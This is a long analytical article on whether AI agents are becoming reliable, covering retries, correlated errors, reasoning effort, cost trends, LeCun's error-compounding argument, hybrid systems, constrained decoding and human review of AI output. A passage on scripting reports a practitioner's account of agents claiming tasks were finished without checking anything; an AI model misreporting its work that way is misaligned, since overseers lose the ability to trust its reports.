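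These models are old and their exact numbers no longer matter much, but the formula applies to any model. The ceiling depends as much on the verifier as on the model, and Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the problem to tasks with poor tests. A firm with thorough tests can therefore gain a lot from retries, while one that checks its agent's letters to customers by asking another model whether they look right should expect less.

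More recently, *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) compared a single call to GPT-5.4 mini with a system that also planned, checked its answer without seeing the correct one, and repaired mistakes. Both answered 1,000 questions about company reports at each of 14 token budgets. The system with checks did better at every budget from 1,500 tokens upwards, so the checking was worth the tokens it used. But at the largest budgets, which ran to 42,000 tokens, it answered about 44% of questions correctly, against 40% for the single call. Planning, checking and repair together therefore removed about one failure in 15. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and a stronger one might check its work better.

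### When different models make the same mistake

An operator might try to avoid persistent errors by comparing answers from several companies' models, but this check misses errors that the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

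Suppose a firm sends a case to a person whenever two models disagree. At the 60% rate of agreement when both models are wrong, the firm would catch only 40% of those cases and treat the rest as confirmed. It would still catch nearly every case that only one model gets wrong, so a second model is useful, though much less so than if the errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after allowing for shared developers and similar designs. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this, since good models would agree on correct answers that were scored as errors. The models tested also predate the current ones, and agreement by chance is more likely on a multiple-choice question than on a long task. Still, the finding is evidence against the hope that better models will be better independent checkers of each other. As models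 improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may be ones that all the leading models make.

### Longer reasoning

Operators can also use the extra computation for one longer attempt. Most current models have a setting for this, usually called effort, and on some tasks it makes a great difference. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports repeated runs of five coding tasks at several effort levels. Given the original description of one fault in an astronomy program, the agent fixed it in 47% of runs at low effort and 99% at high effort. Better instructions also made the agent more consistent, and it succeeded in 99.6% of runs with ten more structured versions of the description. On most of the five tasks, the agent succeeded almost every time at any effort level, so extra reasoning could improve little.

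Across a larger set of tasks, the gains are smaller and eventually stop. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that moving from low to high effort raised an agent's success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Moving from high to maximum effort used another 0.8 million tokens with no measurable improvement. Of those extra tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change and only 12% to failures that the maximum setting fixed. On tasks that the agent solved at both settings, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much.

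Other models follow a similar pattern. *Exstill* (2026) reports that on a coding benchmark run by its developer, GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% at high effort and 34.5% at maximum effort, which used 50% more tokens. The paper also cites earlier research in which extra computation let a small model beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model could already partly solve, which is consistent with the arithmetic of voting.

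The last few points of accuracy also tend to cost the most when an operator can choose between models. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, compares the cheapest ways to reach each score across a set of 150 answers. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for the whole set, 95% costs about $8, and the best score, 98.5%, costs about $28. Going from 95% to 98.5% therefore costs another $20, or about 13 cents an answer, which is a small price for an engineer who would otherwise lose an afternoon to a wrong answer.

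These curves show diminishing returns for the models on sale at one time, but the next generation can reach the same score for much less. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published in March, found that each tenfold rise in cost added about 15 points on a set of abstract puzzles, and concluded that matching human performance would be prohibitively expensive. Newer models have since beaten the scores it examined.

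### Whether a completed task is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling differ, partly because people measure different prices. The largest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises its finding that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a science exam called GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. By mid-2026 it cost $0.0004 a question with GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

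This estimate counts the tokens a model uses as well as their price, so it is closer to the cost of a task than a price list is. However, Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI measured costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier figures. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the decline across Epoch AI's five benchmarks slowed from 66% a quarter to 32% after two years. At 32% a quarter, costs fall about fivefold in a year. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* also relays Epoch AI's own caveat that developers can tune models to well-known tests without improving them as much on real work.

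Buyers' bills often rise while prices fall, because buyers keep moving to newer models that write more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the leading models rose three- to 18-fold. *Razavi-Bench* shows both effects on the same questions. Reaching a given overall score has become much cheaper, and nearly two-thirds of the questions now cost about a cent each to answer reliably. Yet the typical cost of a fully correct answer to a given question has risen, because answers have lengthened faster than token prices have fallen.

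*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is more cautious about the whole market. It compares list prices with a measure of each model's capability and estimates that the price per token, for a given capability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Estimates of the change in price per completed task depend on the starting date. One, starting in September 2025, has the price more than doubling in a year, and another, starting in March 2026, has it falling by over a third. The margin of error on both includes no change, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

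His data do not refute Epoch AI's estimate. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. His per-task figures also cover just 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's measure is more relevant for a firm that has a fixed task and can switch models, and the cost of that task has very probably fallen a great deal. A firm that always buys the newest model may not save anything.

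Falling prices also weaken a common objection to relying on test-time computation. Ord has emphasised that users pay for long reasoning or repeated attempts on every task, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Epoch AI replies that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supports this reply. Redwood measured the length of the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost. Even with the limit at 1/32 of the human cost, that length was doubling about every three months. A 50% success rate is far from dependable, but if costs keep falling, operators will be able to afford more repeated attempts and checks.

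### The cost of the errors that remain

A low price per answer can still be a bad bargain if wrong answers are expensive. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes measuring dollars per correct answer, which is the price per token times the number of tokens used, divided by accuracy. This figure shows when a model with a low token price is expensive because it is verbose or often wrong. But it leaves out the harm done by wrong answers, so redundancy looks wasteful. If one attempt costs a cent and is right 90% of the time, a correct answer costs 1.1 cents. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises that to about 5 cents.

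Suppose instead that the task is to process an invoice and that every undetected error costs $10 to fix. The firm could also pay a clerk 50 cents per invoice to check a single attempt, who catches 80% of the errors. The table gives the total cost per invoice, including the cost of fixing the errors that remain.

| Method | Independent errors | 8 of 10 points persistent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $1.01 | $1.01 |
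| Majority of five | $0.14 | $0.85 |
| One attempt checked by a clerk | $0.71 | $0.71 |

When a model's errors in reading invoices are independent from one run to the next, taking a vote across several runs is far cheaper than paying a clerk to check the results. When most errors recur on every run, the clerk is better value, provided that she catches those errors as readily as the others. Cheaper tokens don't reduce her wages or the cost of finding out what a supplier really charged. Automated checks get cheaper as models do, but checks that use similar models may miss the same errors.

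If computation became ten times cheaper, voting would cost 9 cents per invoice if the model's errors were independent. If the errors were persistent, it would still cost 81 cents, 80 of which would pay for correcting the invoices that the model misreads every time.

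## The case for different architectures and methods

Extra attempts don't help with invoices that a model misreads every time. Some critics blame such errors on the way language models work, and want to replace the models or combine them with other kinds of software. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time and base each token on the ones before it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks long answers produced this way are bound to go wrong. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

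### LeCun's argument that errors compound

LeCun made his argument in a series of posts reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. He defines e as the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is the earlier formula for steps applied to tokens. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that half of all answers would go wrong within about 70 tokens if e were 1%, and within about 700 if it were 0.1%. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but says it cannot eliminate the problem. He said "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in a September 2025 talk reported by PPC Land.

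The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it assumes three things: e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Dropping that assumption doesn't always help language models. In the running-total exercise by Sinha and colleagues, models without written reasoning did worse than the formula predicts because they became less accurate after earlier mistakes. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models with reasoning switched on.

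The risk also varies from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens. In a letter about a refund, for example, the amount and the date matter far more than most other words. If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 key tokens with a 1% risk of error each, and the rest are safe, the answer is right 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens carried the same 1% risk, it would almost never be right.

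Recovery makes the biggest difference. A model cannot go back and delete an early error, as *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) emphasises, but it can write that the last line was wrong and then correct it. Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track. If a model goes off track with probability e at each token and gets back with probability r, its chance of being on track after n tokens is

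r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

The table uses an error rate of 1% per token.

| Length of answer | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per token | 10% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

If a model has any chance of recovering from an error, its success rate levels off instead of falling towards zero. It levels off below 100%, so a model that corrects itself can still be wrong one time in eleven. The rates in the table are only illustrations. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas with real results but has not reported any.

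LeCun's argument also depends on his definition of an error as a token after which no correct answer is possible. If a correct answer may include a mistake and its correction, few tokens in a long chain of reasoning are errors in this sense. But once an agent has paid the wrong supplier, nothing it writes afterwards will undo the payment. The argument is therefore stronger for agents that act without review than for models that write drafts.

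The argument about compounding errors also doesn't explain every failure. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that compounding errors show only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, but a model may also choose a bad plan and execute it perfectly.

Results so far count against the claim that long outputs from autoregressive models must collapse. MAKER made a million error-free moves with an autoregressive model, though it used short calls and a vote on every move. The time horizons METR measures have also grown rapidly without any change to next-token prediction. Neither result shows that errors will vanish. A defender of language models quoted by The Decoder compares next-token training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complex abilities.

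### World models

LeCun wants to replace language models with world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns data from a camera or other sensor into a compact representation, then predicts the next representation instead of every pixel. A robot about to push a cup needs to predict whether the cup will fall, but not how light will reflect off it. The system can compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one.

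This could help with irreversible actions, where LeCun's criticism of language models is strongest, because the system could reject a harmful action before taking it. However, a planner that looks many actions ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors can accumulate too.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and was not the kind of company that "can release a product in three months", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September a vice-president described the company as still in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models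 Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's approach but showed that current models "stay brittle". There is not yet a product whose failure rate a firm could compare with a language model's.

LeCun's claims about human-level intelligence are also separate from whether an invoice-processing agent can become dependable. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still called language models a dead end in July 2026. But he accepts that they are getting very good at writing code and will probably become more useful wherever code can help, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

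### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

In January 2026 LeCun also joined a company that Marcus describes as apparently neurosymbolic in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning.

Symbolic systems and neural networks have opposite weaknesses. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), a column by someone who builds AI systems for companies, describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. One saved a computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year. But people had to enter every rule by hand, and the programs broke down in situations nobody had foreseen. Neural networks can attempt almost any request, but their output is plausible and not always true. Marcus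 wants a network to recognise patterns and symbolic software to do the planning and reasoning.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites a robotics study from Tufts University that used a version of the Towers of Hanoi with blocks. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

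This is good evidence for using a planner when the rules are known. However, the Towers of Hanoi suits a symbolic planner for the same reasons it suited MAKER, and most office work is less orderly. The hybrid also failed in more than one in five attempts at the four-block puzzle, so adding a planner did not remove every failure even here.

In November 2026 Marcus said that AI companies had been surrounding the models in their products with conventional code since late 2023 but didn't want to admit it. Infobae gives Claude Code as an example. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code around the model, more than 500,000 lines of it. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of that code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

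Marcus is right that the leading products are not just language models. But the number of lines of code doesn't show how much each part contributes, and the same code would probably work much less well with a model from 2023. He also defines symbolic AI so broadly, as computer programming, that nearly every AI product is a hybrid, including the ones that fail. The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning was in the conventional code. It is more useful to ask which failures each kind of added software can remove.

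### Making answers repeatable

Operators can try to make a model give the same answer every time by setting its temperature to zero, but identical requests often still produce different answers. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one.

The cause is the way computers round numbers. On a computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model performs huge numbers of such additions. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation by Thinking Machines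 Lab, an AI company, that this happens mainly because the load on the server varies, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work in SGLang, a program for running models. SGLang's developers ran the model Qwen3-8B 50 times on the same prompt in batches of different sizes. Normal operation produced three or four different outputs, depending on the software component used, while the new method produced one. In a harder test, normal operation produced as many as 18. The new method was about 34% slower than normal operation on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version, and LMSYS recommended it mainly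 for debugging and reproducibility.

Repeatable answers make faults much easier to find, because an engineer can reproduce what a customer saw, but they do not make the model more accurate. If the operator of system B, which had a 90% chance of success on every task, removes all randomness, B will always succeed on about 90% of the tasks and always fail on the others, just like system A. Its pass^8 rises from 43% to 90%, but its pass@8 falls from almost 100% to 90%. Retrying no longer helps unless the operator brings back some variation.

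The guarantee also applies only to identical requests, so deterministic inference does nothing for robustness when customers word the same request differently.

### Giving the model the right document

Models also fail because they haven't learned a fact or have learned an outdated version of it. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. An airline could use it to give its chatbot the current refund policy whenever a customer asks about refunds. Retrieval also makes answers easier to check, since the customer can compare them with the passage.

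The search can still return last year's policy or miss an exception on another page. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can misreport it. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on this last step. They gave each model a source text, a question and a list of fields to fill in, so the information was always available. The best model got 83% of the values exactly right when the source was ordinary text. The best result was 67% for text from scanned documents and 24% for meeting transcripts, which were longer.

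An error is especially hard to notice when the model adds a plausible word that isn't in the source. For example, an answer might say "American country music artist" where the source said "country music artist". The format is perfect, so a reader would find the addition only by comparing the answer with the source.

The scoring was harsh, giving a model no credit for writing "United States" instead of "American", or for putting the right items in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 got 80% of values exactly right overall but scored 87% with partial credit for overlapping words. The researchers also switched off reasoning wherever they could, and their company has its own model in the comparison. The rate of errors that would matter to a business is therefore probably well below the 17% that the best text score implies. Still, retrieval cannot remove mistakes that a model makes when it already has the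 correct source.

### Forcing the output into a valid format

Many firms pass a model's output directly to another program, which may stop working if a field is missing or a price arrives as text instead of a number. Constrained decoding prevents this. The operator supplies a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each one takes. At every step, the software blocks any token that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest.

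In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested constrained decoding with five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the models produced valid output 79% to 93% of the time. With constraints, all five did so every time. The constraints also corrected some content errors. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text, and when the software forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right.

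Other mistakes remained under the constraints. One task asked for a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema allowed this because it required only one action. Another model requested both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Both outputs were in a valid format, and the errors were repeatable because Chavan ran the tests at temperature zero. The study is small, but its central point doesn't depend on the sample. A schema can require a number in the price field without ensuring that the number is the correct price.

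The guarantee of a valid format can also fail on complicated schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. The share of valid outputs was 51% when the schema was simply included in the prompt, but only 37% when the researchers used the providers' own constrained modes. The providers rejected some schemas as too complex, including one for CVs that had produced valid output 62% of the time without constraints. No model produced valid output in either mode for financial reports with 369 fields.

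An operator can at least see a refusal, and can then divide the form into smaller parts or send it to a person. More worryingly, GPT-5's accuracy on loan agreements fell from 87% to 70% in the constrained mode. Ferguson and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, suggest that the constraints may leave the model less capacity for the content, but they did not test this.

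*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a better-known study from the University of Waterloo, awards partial credit on structured-output tasks and does not give a failure rate. GPT-4o had the best average score, 76 out of 100. TechRadar's *Even the most advanced AI models fail more often than you think* reported the study as showing that leading models fail one in four tasks, but the scores don't establish that. For data formats, a valid file earns 20% of the marks and the required fields and values earn the rest. A model could score 76 by completing 76% of tasks perfectly and getting nothing for the others, or by producing a valid file every time but leaving out 30% of the required items. An operator would get faulty output on 24% of tasks from the first model and on every task from the second.

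The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Jiang and colleagues specified the format in the prompt and did not use constrained decoding, so their results cannot show whether the providers' constrained modes work, although TechRadar draws a conclusion about those modes from them. Most of the models already scored above 90% at generating common formats such as JSON and HTML, but unusual formats and code for drawing diagrams lowered their averages.

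### Scripting the steps around the model

A firm can also take some decisions away from the model. For a refund, ordinary code can look up the purchase, check that it was made within the last 30 days, cap the amount and send the payment. The model only interprets the customer's message and writes the reply. If a refund takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of refunds correctly. If code does eight of the steps without error, that rises to about 98%.

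Infobae's columnist describes working until 2025 with rules for each case and a model that only wrote text or extracted data. When the model ran ten steps by itself, it would report a task finished without checking anything, or lose track of the middle of a long job. The columnist credits rules outside the model with correcting such faults. This is one practitioner's account and gives no failure rates, but the mechanism is easy to understand. For example, a program can keep a task open until the tests have run, even if the model reports that it is finished.

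The script cannot help if the model misunderstands what the customer wants. If the model reads an exchange request as a refund request, the code will check the date, apply the cap and pay a refund the customer didn't ask for. Scripts also require somebody to foresee each kind of case, as the old expert systems did. A firm can send unforeseen cases to a person, but the more of them there are, the less work it has automated. Scripts are most useful for frequent, similar requests with clear rules. Conventional software already handled these well, but the model lets customers make them in their own words.

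### Proving that an answer is correct

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee. Lean is a language in which people or models can write mathematical proofs that a program checks step by step. If the checker never accepts an invalid proof, verifier errors no longer limit retries, so even a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can keep trying until it finds a valid proof. Miranda notes that such a checker can also reject a single bad step, so the model can go back and try another. This answers LeCun's argument, because early errors no longer have to stay in the result.

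Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, if a mathematician mistypes a condition so that no number satisfies it, a theorem about all numbers that satisfy it is true but worthless.

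In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models, some with formal proofs. For a formalised result, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the Lean statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, match the claim in the manuscript. For the other results, she has to check the whole argument, where a wrong step may look convincing.

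The same method works for software with precise requirements. A firm could prove that its refund program never pays out more than the recorded purchase price, but not that the recorded price is right or that the customer wanted a refund. Much office work has no precise requirements. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair reply to a complaint, so a person still has to judge whether the model has written one.

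## The case that failures persist or move elsewhere in the system

When a person has to judge a model's work, the system's reliability also depends on that person. On the relocation view, failures, or the work of catching them, move from the model to the people and systems around it. Supporters of the strongest form of this view accept that models make fewer mistakes every year. But they expect undetected errors and the work of checking to fall much more slowly, because a better model also changes how well people supervise it and what they ask it to do.

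### Supervisors who lose their skills

The concern that automation moves failures elsewhere is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers did the routine work and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Operators' skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, but after months of only watching a screen, he may overshoot, correct too far and make the process swing back and forth. He also has to take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual, and he may not know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this.

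The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that they relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. An insurer could have the same problem with AI agents. Its current reviewers have settled claims for years and can tell when a decision looks odd. If agents settle all routine claims, new reviewers won't gain that experience, and the harm may appear only years after the firm has declared the system a success.

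Operators can keep their skills by running the plant themselves for part of each shift or practising on a simulator, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

It is unclear on what grounds even trained staff should overrule a computer that their firm uses because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge thought a supervisor in this position could judge only whether a decision seemed acceptable, which she called "an impossible task".

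### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee their attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the monitoring had to be automated with alarms, and asked who would notice if an alarm stopped working.

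Most people who review AI output inspect one item after another instead of watching a display. This kind of work has a related problem, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for a target missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner, and they also want stronger evidence before they report one.

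Reviewers are partly right to want stronger evidence when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80% of wrong refunds and 10% of correct ones. If 10% of refunds are wrong, 47% of her suspicions are justified, but if only 1% are wrong, 7% are. Once she learns that about 12 of every 13 suspicions are unfounded, she will probably start to ignore them. She will then catch a smaller share of the wrong refunds, even though she is as skilled and careful as before.

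### Small faults that combine

Other failures come from interactions between the parts of a system. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Faults that would do little harm separately can then combine into a disaster. Backups and alarms don't always help, because they add parts that can interact.

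A system can also fail when every part works as intended. Suppose a delivery company's agent marks a parcel as lost after five days without a scan, and a shop's agent sends a replacement for every lost parcel. Both rules are sensible, but if a strike stops scanning for a week, the shop will send thousands of unnecessary replacements. More accurate agents would apply the same rules more reliably. A more capable agent might detect the problem, but only if it had information about the strike and permission to depart from its rule.

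### More work and riskier work

People also give a better system more to do, as in the earlier example of the coding assistant. Suppose now that a firm's old model gets 10% of tasks wrong and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. A new model gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch just 50%. The share of tasks with an undetected error is

error rate × (1 − catch rate)

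The table assumes that a reviewer spends two minutes on each task.

| | Old model | New model, same volume | New model, ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Undetected errors | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Share of tasks with an undetected error | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Review time per error caught | 22 minutes | 6 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min |

The model makes 90% fewer errors per task, but undetected errors per task only halve. If the firm gives the new model ten times as much work, total undetected errors rise fivefold. To keep the total at the original 10, the reviewers would have to keep catching 90% of errors. If the new work is also riskier, and each undetected error costs five times as much, the total cost of undetected errors rises 25-fold.

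The firm will also be tempted to stop reviewing, since catching one error now takes almost seven hours of paid work. If it stopped, the number of undetected errors at the higher volume would double to 100.

These rates are only illustrations. If the new model is wrong on 1% of tasks, undetected errors cannot exceed 1% of tasks, the same share as in the old system, even if the reviewers catch nothing. In this example, worse reviewing alone therefore can't make the new system less reliable per task. The harm grows only if the firm gives the system more work or riskier work.

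### Why organisations learn slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and from learning to use those products well. A better model can arrive suddenly, but products and organisations take much longer to change.

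Products improve slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game did no harm. An agent that books travel has to learn partly from real bookings, and its mistakes cost customers money. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting shortfall in reliability the "capability-reliability gap". Much of what an agent needs to know is also not written down, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even each firm.

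The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis, so in the test data it could use a clue that came from the doctors' own diagnosis. A more powerful model trained on the same records might have relied on that clue just as heavily.

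Organisations change more slowly still. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar change with AI, in which people's work increasingly consists of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. They don't think people should approve every action, because that would remove most of the savings. Reviewers would then approve everything without looking, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. Firms will also be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which makes its work harder to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to limit how far this goes, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable.

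Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change, disagree in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. They also point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They think the slow learning that Narayanan and Kapoor describe results from how much data today's AI needs, and that future systems may need far less.

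The objection about data is serious, because an agent that could learn a firm's habits from a few examples would remove much of the delay. The objection about aggressive users counts against the forecast of slow adoption but strengthens the view that failures move elsewhere in the system. If doctors consult a chatbot before their hospital has tested it, they are using it for risky work before anyone has organised the checks.

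Some errors may also persist in the model because people disagree about what counts as correct. Arachne's 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* notes that developers must train one model for users who want different things, so some users will always find its behaviour wrong. Businesses also change, and a model trained at great expense on last year's procedures may fail on this year's. The essay acknowledges that nobody can forecast reliability with much confidence.

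### How Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect unreliability to keep limiting deployment, but in *New Paper* they give three reasons they might be wrong. First, their measures of reliability are partly subjective, although they chose them before running the experiments. Second, high enough accuracy might make the other aspects of reliability unimportant, since users may tolerate a few unpredictable failures. For unattended, high-stakes work, they think this would require between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. Third, reliability may be improving quickly even though accuracy is improving faster. If the reliability trend they measured continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years.

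Rabanser and colleagues reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply slow progress. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months and an agent's hazard rate is constant, each tenfold cut in failures on a fixed task takes a little over a year. Going from 90% to 99.999% success would then take about four and a half years, or about seven and a half with the falling hazard rate that Hamilton found (κ = 0.6). Like the earlier estimates, both figures are extrapolations and don't refute these doubts, but they do show that even a very demanding standard could be years rather than decades away.

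### When moving a failure is an improvement

Defenders of automation can accept that failures move and still argue that everyone is better off. In the example above, undetected errors rose from 10 to 50 because the firm gave the model 9,000 more tasks. Suppose clerks had previously done those tasks and left undetected errors in 1% of them. The firm would have had 100 undetected errors, 10 from the old model and 90 from the clerks, so the new total is half the old one. If nobody had done the extra tasks before, the firm gains 8,960 correct results and 40 undetected errors. That trade-off is excellent for routine letters but could be terrible for drug doses.

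Firms can also automate the checking. One reader of Arachne suggested that the answer to unreliable AI is more AI, because software companies already manage unreliable programmers by having other people test and review their work. An automated check can make errors more common in the work that people still review. Suppose a program flags 500 of the 10,000 tasks as suspicious, including 80 of the 100 errors. Errors now make up 16% of what the reviewers see. If the reviewers catch 90% of those errors, 28 remain undetected instead of 50, and the reviewers read only a twentieth as much.

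This is probably the best answer to the low-prevalence effect, but it depends on how well the program identifies suspicious cases. Bainbridge's question about the alarm also applies to the program. The firm could have people read a random sample of the tasks that the program didn't flag, but a sample of 500 would contain only about one of the 20 errors among those tasks, so the firm might not notice for a long time if the program got worse.

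Other controls limit the harm from an error that nobody catches. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends giving an agent access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible where possible, and using circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. In the parcel example, a daily limit on replacements would have given someone time to find out about the strike.

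### The comparison with aviation

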